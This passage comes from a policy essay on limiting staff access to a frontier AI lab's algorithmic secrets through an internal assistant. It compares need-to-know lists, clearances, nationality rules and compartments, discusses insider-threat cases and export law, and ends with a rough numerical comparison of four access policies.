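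| A foreign national without government clearance who wrote the method | Kept out | Gets in if she passes | Gets in |
| A safety reviewer who has to look across projects | Gets in if cleared | Gets in if she passes | Kept out unless the lab counts reviewing as a need |

Either form of clearance alone gives access to researchers who don't need the method for their work. They may be loyal, but each extra person with access is someone a spy could recruit or a hacker could impersonate. Jack Teixeira and Edward Snowden both held top-level clearances when they took documents they didn't need for their work.

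The clearance rule would also shut a foreign researcher out of a method she invented. The lab can take away her files, but she still knows the method. The rule would protect only later improvements, which she would no longer be making, and it would give her a reason to join a rival. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was a US citizen when they decided to keep the graphite measurements secret, so a citizens-only rule would have excluded both from a secret they created and protected.

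A safety reviewer is the hardest case for need-to-know rules because she can't say in advance which facts she will have to connect. The lab could give her a separate session in each compartment and let her carry only short, standard notes between them. One note might record that a model's behavior changed on Tuesday, and another that its training data changed on Monday. If the notes suggest a connection, the owners of both compartments can approve a joint session. She would still see more than almost anyone else, so she should go through the lab's strictest vetting, and someone outside her team should review what she opens.

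A lab should therefore require both tests for its most valuable methods. The project list should name the people who have a reason to see the secret, and the lab should use its own vetting only to remove people from that list. Government clearance is necessary only for work involving information the government has classified.

### Nationality rules

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because its access controls couldn't limit Fable 5 to US citizens. The law firm describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.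 The department lifted the controls on June 30.

The order applied to access to models, not to the secrets behind them, but a similar order could cover an internal assistant. A lab that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals might then have to switch the assistant off for everyone. It would be sensible to record each employee's export status in case the law requires it, but not to use that status to judge who is trustworthy.

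Under existing export law, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Chipmakers and defense contractors have handled this rule for decades with written plans for who may see what. Some exceptions cover partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so a company may need a separate license for each one. The rules on military technology are more flexible in one respect, because nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access and companies may screen for "substantive contacts" such as regular travel, business ties or continuing links with a country's agents.

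The Alfozan case shows an advantage of judging people by their contacts. In *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported that he had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade before joining OpenAI. US export rules generally treat green-card holders like citizens, so a test based on those rules would have let him through. A review of foreign contacts might have raised questions about his alleged exchanges with Saudi officials, if he had disclosed them or the company had found them.

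Some US senators think no vetting is good enough for Chinese citizens. According to New Kerala, they argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work and that the government intimidates people overseas. They object that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work at US national laboratories in fiscal year 2024. Coercion is a real danger, and a loyal researcher with parents in China may be more exposed to it than a disloyal one without family there. But a nationality rule would miss American citizens with relatives in China, who can face the same pressure.

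Nationality would be a crude test even if risk differed greatly between nationalities. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees come from one country, and three of the lab's five hostile insiders are among them. People from that country would then be six times as likely to be hostile as their colleagues (0.3% against 0.05%). Denying access to everyone from that country would block three hostile insiders and 997 loyal employees, and leave the other two hostile insiders with access.

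US discrimination law also limits how a lab can restrict access. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat staff differently because of their national origin. Its exception for security requirements imposed under a federal statute or presidential order would probably not cover a vetting tier that a lab designed itself. A separate immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and it protects refugees and people with asylum as well as citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations about how it had checked new employees' status for export-control purposes. The immigration law doesn't cover access to files, but a file restriction that amounted to a test of national origin could still violate Title VII.

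### Who would be shut out

A strict nationality rule would exclude a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This estimate may not reflect the labs' own staff. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a study of top US researchers, found that most were late in their careers or retired and that about 74% had held university posts while publishing. The 70% also includes many people who are now US citizens.

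*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Labs were immigrants, and seven were born in China. *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (Institute for Progress, 2025) found that 25 of 42 leading US AI startups had at least one immigrant founder.

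Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. The study doesn't show whether any of them took secrets, but it suggests that a rule excluding all 100 because some might return to China would mostly have excluded people who stayed.

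Suspicion can drive people away. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They add that many high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. The Lowdown Blog (2025) carries a report that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He stayed in the country, but Anthropic lost him, and whatever he remembered, to a competitor.

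Some people who want tighter security also want more foreign staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. That would help foreign staff meet a citizenship requirement, but a foreign government could still put pressure on their relatives.

### Secrets first, weights first, or neither

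In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that labs are already developing the algorithmic secrets behind much more powerful future systems, so those secrets need the strongest protection years before the finished weights do. He thinks that keeping them could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He wants labs to vet, separate and closely monitor the people who need the details of each breakthrough, and he expects that stopping a determined state will eventually take government help and security clearances. To those who say American labs would stay ahead even if their secrets leaked, he replies that the labs need a lead of one or two years, not one or two months, to have time to make powerful AI safe.

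Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and no public evidence settles whether he was right. His dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024, for allegedly leaking information, also shows how contested rules about sensitive information can be. He has said that the document he shared wasn't sensitive, and that the company also held against him a memo he had sent to the board about its weak security.

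*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs first give their riskiest internal models enough protection to stop most state operations, because these models may be more capable than public versions or lack their safeguards. It suggests considering stronger protection for proprietary algorithms as a later extension. Putting models first is reasonable, since a thief can use stolen weights immediately, but labs can protect both at once. Protecting weights against states takes new hardware and guarded buildings, while restricting access to a few recipes takes mostly software and some of their owners' time.

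Others object to secrecy itself. When Szilard and his colleagues proposed hiding their fission research, Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Open research lets more people check results and build on them, and the benefits cross borders. The founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI earned his doctorate in the United States, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups now build on the company's openly released models. This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't support letting an insider sell a method to a single buyer, because the public doesn't benefit from a private sale.

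Restricting access also raises a concern about power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that a narrow group increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on criteria that outsiders can't see. It asks who sets the levels of access, by what published standards, and what people can do if they are denied access. The article is about access to models, but a lab's own staff could fairly ask the same questions about an internal assistant. RUSI also says that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. AI Frontiers favors both more disclosure to the government about internal models and stronger protection against theft. It says that clearances for key personnel "might also be appropriate" at companies whose models affect national security.

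Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether a lab should keep a given insight secret, because spreading it might do good or harm depending on what it makes possible. Their framework, which they call "descriptive rather than prescriptive", sets out what a lab would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. This approach suits a lab's decision about its assistant better than a general rule would, because the lab has to identify the secret and the attacker before it restricts anyone.

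### Four policies compared

To compare the options roughly, the count below uses a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, five of them hostile, and ten secrets worth special protection. It adds up how many of those secrets the assistant would reveal to each hostile employee.

| Policy | Secrets exposed to hostile employees | Attacker it could help stop | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to all staff | 50 | Amateurs without a login (OC1) | Almost none until a theft |
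| Permission mirroring | 20 | Opportunists who steal one account (OC2) | Correcting and maintaining permissions |
| Mirroring, plus compartments for the ten secrets | 0.4 | Insiders outside the project (OC3); limits what one planted spy can take | Delays and approvals at ten boundaries |
| Full division by clearance level | 7.5 | Some state recruitment (OC4), but not a spy who passes vetting | Vetting, slower work across the lab and lost recruits |

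The figure for mirroring assumes that each employee's permissions cover four of the ten secrets. The figure for compartments assumes that each has 40 members, who are as likely to be hostile as other employees. The figure for the last policy assumes that 1,500 people are cleared to see all ten secrets and that vetting makes them half as likely to be hostile as the average employee. All of these inputs are guesses. The third column also assumes that the rest of the lab's security is equally strong, since limits on the assistant can't protect secrets stored on an unsecured server.

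Full division costs the most but exposes secrets far more than the compartments do, because it lets 1,500 people see everything, while the compartments let only 40 people see each secret. Even if spies' attention made the compartments' members ten times as likely to turn hostile, the number of hostile members would rise only to 4. Vetting the members could halve that number without affecting other employees. A lab could also combine full division with a project list for each secret, as RAND's highest level does, but the lists would provide most of the protection against insiders.

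The best choice for most frontier labs is permission mirroring for ordinary work and compartments for a few long-lived secrets. Mirroring takes little time away from research, so no lab has a good reason to go without it. Only people who are on a project's list and have passed the lab's own vetting should have access to the compartments.

The answer would differ for some organizations. A startup of 30 people who all work on the same model would gain almost nothing from compartments, because nearly everyone would be on every list. If the government classified a lab's methods, the lab would have to require clearances, but it would still need the lists to decide which cleared people could see what.
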